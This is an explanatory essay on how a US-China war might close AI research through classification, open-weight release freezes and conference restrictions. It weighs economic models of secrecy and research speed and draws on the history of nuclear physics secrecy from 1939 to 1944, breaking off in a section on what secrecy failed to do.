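# Would War End Open AI Research? Classification, Open Publication and Open Weights

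## What secrecy in AI research would consist of

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's well-known AI systems, including chatbots, use it. It began as an academic field, and researchers still post their papers online for anyone to read, often with the code, and present them at large yearly conferences. Some companies also release finished models for the public to download, while others tell outsiders very little about how their systems work.

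A major war could change these habits. In the Second World War, governments took over large parts of physics, radar and codebreaking and kept the results secret. A war between the United States and China would involve two countries that, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), "together dwarf the rest of the world" in AI research. Whether the two governments would impose secrecy on the field is a separate question from whether secrecy would slow AI progress or speed it up. A state may want secrecy but be unable to impose it, or may impose it and harm its own researchers most.

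### Open publication, open weights and closed models

Open publication means putting research methods and results where anyone can read them, in papers, preprints (papers posted before peer review) or code. It concerns knowledge about how to build models, not the models themselves.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control every dealing you have with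 it while others let you take it home. People who download a model can retrain it for their own purposes and can also remove its safeguards.

Open weights usually come without the training data or the code that produced them. The Cato Institute, a think tank that argues against restrictions on open models, reserves the term "open source" in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* for models whose developers release the data and code too, though other writers use the term more loosely. Releasing the weights reveals only part of what a lab knows. Outsiders learn the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, because they need it to run the model, but they don't learn which data the lab chose or which training runs failed.

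Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Customers send it questions and pay by the amount of text, and nobody outside the company can inspect or alter its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has open weights. Moonshot launched it on 24 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, on 5 November. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, put the file at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. No single consumer graphics card can hold even the compressed file, so "anyone can run it" here means any university or company with a rack of suitable servers.

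### Three measures a state at war could take

The most drastic measure is classification, a government decision that makes it a crime to pass certain information to people without clearance (official permission to see it). In the United States, the rules come from presidential orders. The order that President Obama signed in 2009 set four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision; the government must own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it; the information must fall into one of a list of categories; and the official must judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, because private companies build the leading American models, largely with private money. To classify their methods under such a rule, the government would first have to bring the work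 under its control, for instance by contract.

Classification would restrict almost every way researchers share a method. A scientist who knew a classified training technique could not publish it, present it openly, release code that contained it, or explain it to a colleague without clearance. Since the United States ordinarily gives clearance only to its own citizens, many people now working in American labs would lose access to parts of their own projects. But classification could not withdraw a paper from the thousands of people who had already downloaded it, or stop a researcher abroad from finding the same technique independently. A company could also continue to sell access to a model while keeping its training method secret.

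A milder form of secrecy already exists in peacetime. In December 2026 the National Security Agency, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, urged an immediate move to stronger encryption after leading AI companies privately told the government of previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. According to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an official declined to say which companies had found the weaknesses, and what they had found remained unclear. Anthropic had published other, highly theoretical results on encryption that same week. Outside cryptographers could therefore read Anthropic's results but knew only that the other findings existed. They cannot build on the undisclosed findings whether law or discretion keeps them secret, though the difference matters greatly to an employee who discloses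 them.

A government could also restrict models without restricting research. A release freeze would halt new open-weight releases but leave existing models in circulation. It would stop outsiders from getting new models to run, study and modify. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore keep working on other people's servers, and their owners could keep improving them. A freeze would not affect papers, and it need not cut off paying customers.

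Developers can already separate downloads from online access. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires a separate decision and risk assessment for each, so approval for the website or the API does not extend to the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched off, since the downloaded file doesn't include them. DeepSeek has not closed any particular model under this policy, but a firm with such a procedure could comply with a freeze quickly and without shutting down its business.

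The last measure would restrict contact between people through rules on who may attend a conference, submit to it or write papers together. A small example came in March 2026 from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which is among the largest gatherings in machine learning and is organised by an American foundation. Its handbook for the year linked to a broad government database of entities under US sanctions, which seemed to shut out Chinese companies such as Huawei. *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (Baptista) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science professionals, responded by saying it would stop funding members' trips to NeurIPS and stop counting NeurIPS papers as results in its funding programmes. The organisers withdrew the ban four days after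 it appeared. They apologised, blamed miscommunication with their legal team, and said they had never meant to go beyond US law, which required them to exclude only the people and bodies on a much narrower list.

The narrower rule is still in force, and it applies wherever the organiser holds the conference. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* policy, peer review, editing and publishing count as "services" that US law forbids an American body to provide to people and institutions on that list. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled its December meeting for Sydney, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. A change in American sanctions could therefore bar a Chinese author from a conference in Australia, and a Chinese funding rule could also prevent that author from attending.

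Restrictions on contact cut off conversation, recruitment, shared projects and the criticism that comes with review, but papers can still circulate. An author whom NeurIPS turns away can post the paper online the same afternoon, and a reader in the other country can download it. How much knowledge spreads this way depends on how much of a method can be put in writing, and experienced researchers tend to think that a good deal is left out.

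### Who is open and who is closed in late 2026

Even without a war, AI research is already half closed. The leading American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep secret the weights of their best models and most of their training methods. These companies hold much of the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. On Arena, a website that ranks models by users' blind votes between them, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic took all ten top places in the overall ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, and no Chinese model reached the top twenty, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). This is a rough indication of who leads, because the votes record what users like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do.

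Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin also cites an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after that list. A few days before Moonshot released the model's weights, 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that it scored highest among models with open or promised weights on a composite index of nine tests from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

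The national pattern has exceptions on both sides. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer some open-weight models alongside their closed ones. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's release, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released its newest flagship without weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect that decision with worries about cyberattacks and with draft Chinese export controls from October 2026 that could cover "world-leading" language models. An export control is a rule that forbids the transfer of listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. If Chinese labs keep withholding weights for such reasons in peacetime,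 a wartime freeze would stop fewer releases.

Universities have changed least in the field, and professors still publish because academic careers depend on it. Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the largest contributor to NeurIPS in 2025, according to a count by AI World, a tool that maps the industry, cited in The Wire China. So the open literature that American researchers read is increasingly Chinese.

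### Two effects on the pace of progress

Secrecy would affect the pace of AI progress in two opposed ways. One is that it would slow the spread of methods and results from the group that found them to the rest of the field. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the neural network architecture behind today's models, and that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed how others in the industry work. If that exchange stopped, each side would have to rediscover what the other knows or do without it. Rao expects "a massive loss", which is an informed judgement and not a measurement.

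Concentrated state effort has the opposite effect. In such a programme, a government pools people, money and equipment behind one goal, usually in secret. Rival companies that now hide their methods from one another would share them, and the government could provide computing power that no single company can buy. But secret programmes usually practise compartmentalisation, which limits each worker to the information needed for their task, and this may undo some of the gains from pooling.

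These effects can fall on different people, so the frontier and the whole field can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are ten equally good labs: three in the United States, three in China and four in third countries, which may be neutral or allied with one of the two. Each lab finds and publishes one useful improvement a year, and no two labs find the same one. After a year, every lab can use all ten improvements.

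Now suppose that Washington and Beijing each merge their three labs into a secret programme, while the other four labs go on publishing. If merging adds nothing, each programme has its own three improvements plus the four it can read about, or seven, and the frontier moves more slowly than in peacetime. If state money and equipment triple what the merged labs discover, each programme has nine of its own plus the same four, or thirteen, and the frontier moves faster than in peacetime. If their discoveries only doubled, the frontier would move at its peacetime pace. The third-country labs have only four in either case, so even with the tripling, the average across all ten labs falls from ten to 9.4.

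The example exaggerates the harm from secrecy in at least two respects. Real labs often hit on the same idea at about the same time, so outsiders lose less than a whole improvement when one lab hides a result. Also, unlike the ten open labs in the example, the leading American companies already hold back much of what they find (some of it leaks when employees change jobs), so classifying their work would take less from everyone else. Chinese labs share more, so the rest of the world might well lose more from Beijing's secrecy than from Washington's, even though the American labs are ahead.

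The evidence on all of this is indirect, because no two states with advanced AI industries have fought a major war with each other, and modern machine learning research has never been classified on a large scale. Economists can work out how secrecy alters the speed of research under stated assumptions. Historians have described fields that became secret, such as nuclear physics, radar and cryptography, and statistical studies have measured what happened to inventors and scientists when governments kept patents secret or wars broke off scientific contact. Measurements of AI research today can show how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how much American and Chinese researchers still work together. Legal analysis helps show what governments may do, and the controls they have adopted or proposed in peacetime suggest what they are inclined to do. Only forecasts and scenarios deal with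 the war itself, and they rest on their makers' judgement.

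## Theory: how secrecy changes the speed of research

Long before anyone asked it about AI, economists debated whether firms do more research when they can keep the results to themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the debate to machine learning in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, when he knew of no academic work directly on the subject. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as promptly as is practicable. Wartime classification would do the opposite, so his reasoning can be applied in reverse, with some care.

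### Openness and the incentive to do research

Bostrom thought openness clearly helps in the short run. Copying an algorithm costs almost nothing, and one person's use of it doesn't prevent anyone else's, so publishing existing results spreads them faster. He expected the effect to be small because so much was already public in 2017. More openness would probably have a larger effect today, because the leading American labs are now largely closed.

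Over a few years, incentives start to matter. A firm that has to give away its discoveries can't charge monopoly prices for them, so it may spend less on making them. Bostrom takes this argument from the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. On their view, secrecy means that fewer people use each idea now, but it leads to more ideas later.

Yet firms publish research even when no rule requires it, and Bostrom gives several reasons. Doing original work teaches a firm's staff enough to understand other people's research. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a head start even when the idea is public. A firm may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a mining company invents a way to reach ore it already owns. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, so a lab that forbids it may struggle to hire. Classification would remove this reason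 to join, though wartime recruits may have other motives.

Bostrom thinks a lab that chooses to be more open probably speeds progress, at least in theoretical work. He calls the effect ambiguous when a rule pushes every lab to be more open, because the rule also changes what everyone can expect to earn. Classification is a rule that pushes every lab toward secrecy, so his argument doesn't tell us whether it would slow research. A company keeps a method secret so that it can sell something its rivals can't, but in a state programme that merges the rivals and pays them by contract, the government's budget largely sets the level of investment, and protected returns matter much less.

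### Five groups looking for ideas

In a footnote, Bostrom gives a small model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, each researcher finds ideas at a fixed rate, so *n* researchers find them at *n* times that rate. The same arithmetic applies to whole groups. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose five research groups each independently find 30% of the important ideas in a year. Each group misses a given idea with probability 0.7, so all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and together they find about 83% of the ideas. Every group can use all of those ideas if everyone publishes, but only its own 30% if all five keep their findings secret.

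If a government pools three of the groups in a secret project, the project holds 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That is more than twice what a lone group holds but less than what the open field holds. The project would need the effort of five groups, as many as the whole field began with, to match the open field. With the effort of eight groups, it would hold 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

These figures assume that the project learns nothing from outside. If the other two groups keep publishing, the three-group project reads their work and still holds 83%, as it did before it went secret, while the two outsiders fall to 51%. In this example, the project loses nothing by going secret unless the other groups stop publishing too, as they might in a war in which both sides classify their research.

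Pooling also assumes that everyone in the project knows what everyone else has found, which compartmentalisation is meant to prevent. Suppose a finding made by one team has only a 50% chance of reaching any other team. A team in the three-group project then holds about 49% instead of 66%. In the eight-group project the figure drops from 94% to 78%, which is below the open field even though the project has 60% more effort. The eight-group project matches the open field only if each finding has about a 61% chance of reaching any other team. A director who sees everything still has the full 94%, so the damage depends on whether researchers need other teams' ideas themselves or only need instructions from someone who has them.

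Small gaps in ideas can lead to large gaps in results. In Bostrom's footnote, building an AI system takes several key ideas, and a group that lacks one of them fails. If a system needs five, a lone group has all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, compared with about 12% for the three-group project, 40% for the open field and 74% for the eight-group project. The lone group is much further behind the open field here than it is on any single idea, where the chances are 30% and 83%. The more ideas a breakthrough requires, the more a closed world favours large groups, which is one reason a government might expect to gain from closing research.

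### Computing power, leaks and returns

A shortage of computing power may limit research more than a shortage of ideas. A group that already has more ideas than it can test gains little by reading about others. Secrecy would slow such a group only slightly, and a government that gathered chips in one place might gain a good deal. Bostrom makes the related point that once everyone knows the same algorithms, unequal access to computing power and data is the main remaining difference between developers.

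How much a larger stock of chips speeds up research is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace. On that assumption, a secret project with eight groups' equipment works about 2.8 times as fast as one group and holds 64% of the ideas instead of 94%. Whether it still beats the open field depends on why returns diminish. If the cause is that large projects are unwieldy, five separate groups avoid the problem and lead with 83% of the ideas. If ideas get harder to find as the whole field's effort grows, the five groups slow down too and hold only 55%, so the secret project leads.

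Leaks weaken the effect of secrecy. If all five groups go secret, but half of what each one finds reaches each of the others within the year, each group holds about 63%, closer to the open field's 83% than to the 30% of perfect secrecy. Whole models can leak as well as ideas. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and developers built a family of derivative models from it.

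Ideas also spread when staff change employers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites legal scholarship on why American trade secret law doesn't stop employees from taking their general knowledge and skill to a new employer. It also cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. Classification would prevent much of this spread because it covers what employees know as well as the files they carry. A war would probably stop most movement between American and Chinese labs anyway. An estimate of how much secrecy slows research would therefore be too low if it assumed that ideas would keep leaking as freely as they do between companies today.

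The example treats ideas as separate items, but researchers build on one another's work. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from superconductors and Formula 1 to 385 AI tasks, and recorded each time an attempt beat the previous best. These records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The paper reproduces this pattern with a model in which each attempt either starts afresh or changes one part of the best solution so far. In the model, the number of records over a long run of attempts is roughly proportional to the share of attempts that build on the best solution. If secrecy halved that share, the same number of attempts would yield about half as many records. The real loss would be smaller, because a group that can't see the best solution can still improve its own.

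Secrecy might make up for some of this by raising investment. In the economic model of *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), firms decide whether to release their AI models, and a firm with a larger lead over open rivals has more reason to stay closed. In the model of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a developer can be more open and still keep its customer when a newcomer's product can't make much use of what it discloses. So the incentive to keep secrets is strongest for leaders whose methods are easy to copy.

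But the extra investment would have to be large to offset the effect of secrecy. In the five-group example, a perfectly secret group would have to raise its effort fivefold to keep the 83% it had under open publication. If half of all findings leak, each group needs about 1.9 times its old effort. Commercial incentives might produce a near-doubling, but a fivefold rise seems more likely to come from a government.

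### Races

Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on how fast AI develops. He worried more that it would make the race closer near the end. If everyone has the same algorithms, many developers stay close to the front, and a leader who pauses to make a system safe may lose the lead to somebody less careful. He imagines a safety method that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer would need a lead of more than six months to do this and stay ahead. On this reasoning, secrecy could slow the final stretch, because a developer with a long lead has time to pause. That depends on secrecy producing a long lead, which is doubtful if two large states each run a secret programme of about the same strength.

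Gan, an economist, reaches the opposite conclusion about openness. In his model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives sooner is more likely to win. Going faster also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. Gan takes some of his numbers from a published scenario and assumes the rest. With those numbers, the labs finish the last stage of development in 18 months, while a common rule chosen in their joint interest would have them take 69 months.

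Now suppose every lab publishes its findings the moment it has them. No lab can get ahead, so no lab wins a prize for speed. Each lab's research also moves all three labs forward together, so each one bears the full risk that its own work creates. The labs therefore choose to do less research and slow to the coordinated pace. In Gan's model, openness slows progress even though ideas spread instantly.

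Bostrom assumes that openness still leaves a lead worth winning, because a developer with more chips, or with one last insight, can come first. Gan assumes that it removes any such lead, though he admits that real releases fall short of his ideal because they arrive late, labs hold some work back, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. His model leaves out those rivals, who would be the main concern in a war between the United States and China. His result also depends on labs fearing catastrophe enough to slow down once there is no lead to win, and governments at war may fear defeat more than catastrophe.

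### Whom publication helps

A government at war might accept slower progress overall if secrecy hurt the enemy more than its own side. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyzes what determines which side secrecy hurts more, though it focuses more on criminals and propagandists than on armies.

They ask whether an attacker would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it himself or from other attackers, and whether he has the skill and resources to use it. They don't accept the excuse that someone else will publish soon, because they want researchers to consider what the whole field should do. They ask the same two questions about the defender, and also whether a fix exists, how many people will look for one, and how easily it spreads.

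How much publication helps defenders varies greatly between fields. When someone reveals a software flaw, the maker can often write and distribute a patch within weeks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a method of enriching uranium helps defenders even less, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged that publication helps defenders less in AI than in software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can change quickly, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They were writing when fake text and speech were the main worry. Much of the concern in 2026 is about models that find software flaws, which can be patched, so their judgement may apply less well now.

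They also observe that publication matters most to people who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". A state with leading labs of its own is above that range for most ideas. In the five-group example, a rival that pools three groups finds 66% of the ideas by itself, so hiding an idea keeps it from that rival for the year only about a third of the time. The overlap between labs therefore makes secrecy less harmful to the field but also less useful as a weapon.

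A paper's insight is most useful to strong groups that nearly found it themselves, code to weaker groups, and weights to those who can't afford to train a model. If so, a release freeze would mainly hurt people without much money, and classifying methods would mainly hurt capable labs without access to them, including those in allied countries.

### How long withholding delays each side

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes a similar question mathematically for a model that a lab has already built. The lab can keep it on its own servers, give chosen defenders an early copy before releasing it to everyone, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. A planner compares the benefits and harms of the four policies over time and gives less weight to later years.

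Withholding a model only delays others' access to one, since they can build a substitute, steal one, or download one from a foreign lab. Commey treats the wait for access as random, with a constant yearly rate of λ_S for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and λ_D for defenders scattered across many organisations. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so his illustrative starting values of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

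His main result is that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D. This is because release adds most to those who would otherwise still have no substitute, and after *t* years they make up a fraction e^(−λ*t*) of each group. With the starting values and a model equally useful to both sides, after one year release adds 39% of the model's value for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

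The result reverses if defenders get substitutes faster. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to defenders. The result can also reverse when adversaries are faster, if the model is much more useful to them. In one of Commey's cases, the adversary gets a substitute four times as fast, but release still favours the adversary because the model is worth five times as much in attack as in defence. Withholding is also better, however quickly states find substitutes, if unskilled attackers with no other route to the model would do enough damage.

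Commey then ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Withholding came out best in 18% of them. The figure fell to 8% when he narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened them, so it reflects the ranges he chose more than how often withholding would be best in practice.

The United States and China both have strong labs, so each would probably face an adversary that already has an adequate substitute, a case Commey treats separately. Withholding then denies the adversary little and may deprive one's own defenders of a tool. It makes sense only if the misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the loss to defenders.

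His equations also leave out shocks, such as a war, that would disrupt every route to a substitute at once. If Washington and Beijing froze releases in the same month, countries that rely on foreign downloads would lose their main sources of new models. Third countries without strong labs would face the longest delays, though neither government had set out to delay them.

### Which quantities decide the answer

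The results of all these models depend on a few quantities, and the five-group example shows how. The table gives the share of a year's useful ideas that a group or project can use when the 30% is replaced by a lower and a higher figure.

| Arrangement | Each group finds 10% | Each group finds 30% | Each group finds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Three groups pooled in secret | 27% | 66% | 94% |
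| Eight groups' effort in secret, half of findings passed between teams | 37% | 78% | 97% |
| Five groups that publish | 41% | 83% | 99% |
| Eight groups' effort in secret, all findings shared | 57% | 94% | over 99% |

The rows rank in the same order in every column. Whether a secret project beats the open field depends on how much effort the state adds and how freely findings move inside the project. A group cut off from the others loses about three quarters of what it could have used when ideas are hard to find, and about two fifths when they are easy to find.

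No model can supply these values. Studies of patents that governments kept secret in past wars give some idea of how much secrecy held back later inventors. The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough guide to how soon substitutes appear, but Commey warns that a gap between release dates doesn't show how long a particular group needs to get a model and put it to use. He lists that time, for adversaries and for defenders, among six quantities that nobody has yet measured.

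## Case history: nuclear physics from 1939 to 1955

In December 1938 German chemists found that a neutron, one of the particles that make up an atom's nucleus, could split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process physicists called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Nuclear physics was then an open field, and laboratories in several countries published results on fission within weeks. In early 1939 a few physicists had to guess how long they could delay an enemy by withholding a discovery.

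### Szilard's pact and Joliot-Curie's refusal

Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard first proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication a matter of scientific morality. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that a chain reaction might make bombs possible. He added that he might cable if the Americans agreed to withhold their results.

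No cable came, and in March the French group reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing Columbia's papers.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French to propose a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Authors would meanwhile send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that anyone could keep such results from military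 experts, went along.

Joliot-Curie rejected the proposal. He cabled that it was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutron results from the Washington group. Szilard answered that those results concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he favoured publishing at once. He explained his position more fully in a letter dated 19 April, accepting the principle of a pact but insisting that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

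His colleagues later recalled other motives. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement when, as far as they knew, its promoters were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and they thought a bomb was many years away.

Szilard countered that if the Americans didn't publish, Joliot-Curie would have to stop too, because they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. A secret group in the five-group example has the same advantage over groups that publish. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to decide, thought secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too.

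On 22 April *Nature* published a French paper estimating that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits it with prompting official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. It is hard to say how much time a pact would have gained. Physicists in Paris and New York had found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and by October, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, physicists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission.

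### How American journals closed

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in neutral countries, including the United States, mostly continued. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to act to keep fission research secret. By April 1940, the only response had been an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

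In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. He then tried to stop Fermi from publishing a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually asked him to keep the figure secret.

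German scientists made their own measurement of carbon later that year and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon as a moderator and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication of the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the clearest case in which secrecy denied an enemy something useful, though it worked only because the German measurement was wrong. The secrecy also misled allies. The French physicists who fled to Britain in 1940 had settled on heavy water too, and the British followed them.

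In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two Berkeley physicists who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made a new element, neptunium. They didn't see its relevance to bombs. Weeks earlier, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper arguing that uranium in a reactor would change, step by step, into a new element that would itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and neptunium was the first step towards it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested at the Berkeley letter.

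The protest helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had talked at length with Szilard about secrecy. He had proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. Editors would send him papers they were unsure about printing, and a few physicists would read them and recommend whether to print. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project that the government released in 1945, Smyth stresses that the arrangement was wholly voluntary. Within a year 237 journals had joined, and the committee covered every field of military interest.

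Breit told Weart in a 1975 interview, *Gregory Breit*, that he had trusted his reviewers without any official clearance. He had left out Szilard, who had argued longest for secrecy, because some people were prejudiced against him. The reviewers passed the withheld papers among themselves, so the main American groups could still learn from one another. Breit also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, which addressed the worry about credit that had troubled the French.

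Smyth notes that the committee soon had almost nothing to read, because most American physicists had moved into war work. The number of papers published in those years therefore reflects mobilisation as well as censorship.

### The state takes over

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that physicists, above all Szilard, had started the secrecy. Generals and security officers became involved later. In June 1940 President Roosevelt put the uranium committee under a new National Defense Research Committee, which awarded research contracts to universities and companies. In 1942 the US Army took charge of the effort to build a bomb, which it named the Manhattan Project.

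The government then asked newspapers to keep the same silence as journals. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, head of the Office of Censorship, wrote to some 13,000 daily and weekly papers and every radio station in the country. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017), he asked them to avoid mentioning atomic energy, the military use of cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles), or any of a list of substances from uranium to hafnium. Editors faced no fines for ignoring him. Most complied, though thousands of them learned from the request which subjects mattered.

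In March 1944 *The Cleveland Press* described a guarded "mystery city" in New Mexico, naming it as Los Alamos and its director as J. Robert Oppenheimer. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, stopped other outlets from following up the story and considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific. He dropped the idea when he learned that the reporter was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have learned nothing from the article.

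### The Manhattan Project as a concentrated effort

For its first two years the American uranium programme was secret but poorly funded. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940, and by November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects totalling about $300,000. Spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, according to monthly accounts from an official history that a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The project's average daily spending that month was about twelve times the early $300,000. The total came to about $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war.

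The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Construction crews at the largest sites lost between a sixth and a fifth of their members every month, so Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced uranium-235 (the form of uranium that splits most readily) and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, employed a couple of thousand people at most. Most of the money and labour went into making these materials, which open publication could not have supplied.

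Groves kept the large workforce quiet by compartmentalising information. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, coloured badges showed how much each person was allowed to know, and construction workers and junior engineers were usually near the lowest level of access. Smyth, who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself, because they restricted discussion between divisions.

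Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos more loosely. Scientists with white badges could attend his regular lectures on the project's progress and unsolved problems. Groves disliked the practice, but Oppenheimer argued that people designing a single device had to understand one another's difficulties. Edward Condon, his associate director, left after a few weeks in 1943, partly because he thought Groves's security rules would hamper the work.

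Szilard blamed compartmentalisation for an eighteen-month delay to the bomb, because scientists who couldn't compare notes failed to draw obvious conclusions. The figure is a guess by a participant who had fought the Army's rules for years. He also complained of too little money before December 1941 and trouble obtaining materials afterwards, so his own account attributes the delay to several causes.

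Breit's censorship was in force from the middle of 1940, yet the work went slowly until money and top priority arrived about eighteen months later. It then went very fast, with the secrecy still in place. This suggests that money and priority account for most of the speed. We can't tell from this whether secrecy slowed the work or sped it up, since no government ran an equally well-funded project in the open. The project also began with fission, the release of neutrons and the special role of uranium-235 already in print, so its success is weak evidence of how a field fares when its basic ideas are secret from the start.

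### What secrecy failed to do

A sudden drop in publication can itself reveal information. During the war, TIME reported that American science journals had accepted voluntary censorship, that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk to one issue a month because it lacked publishable work.

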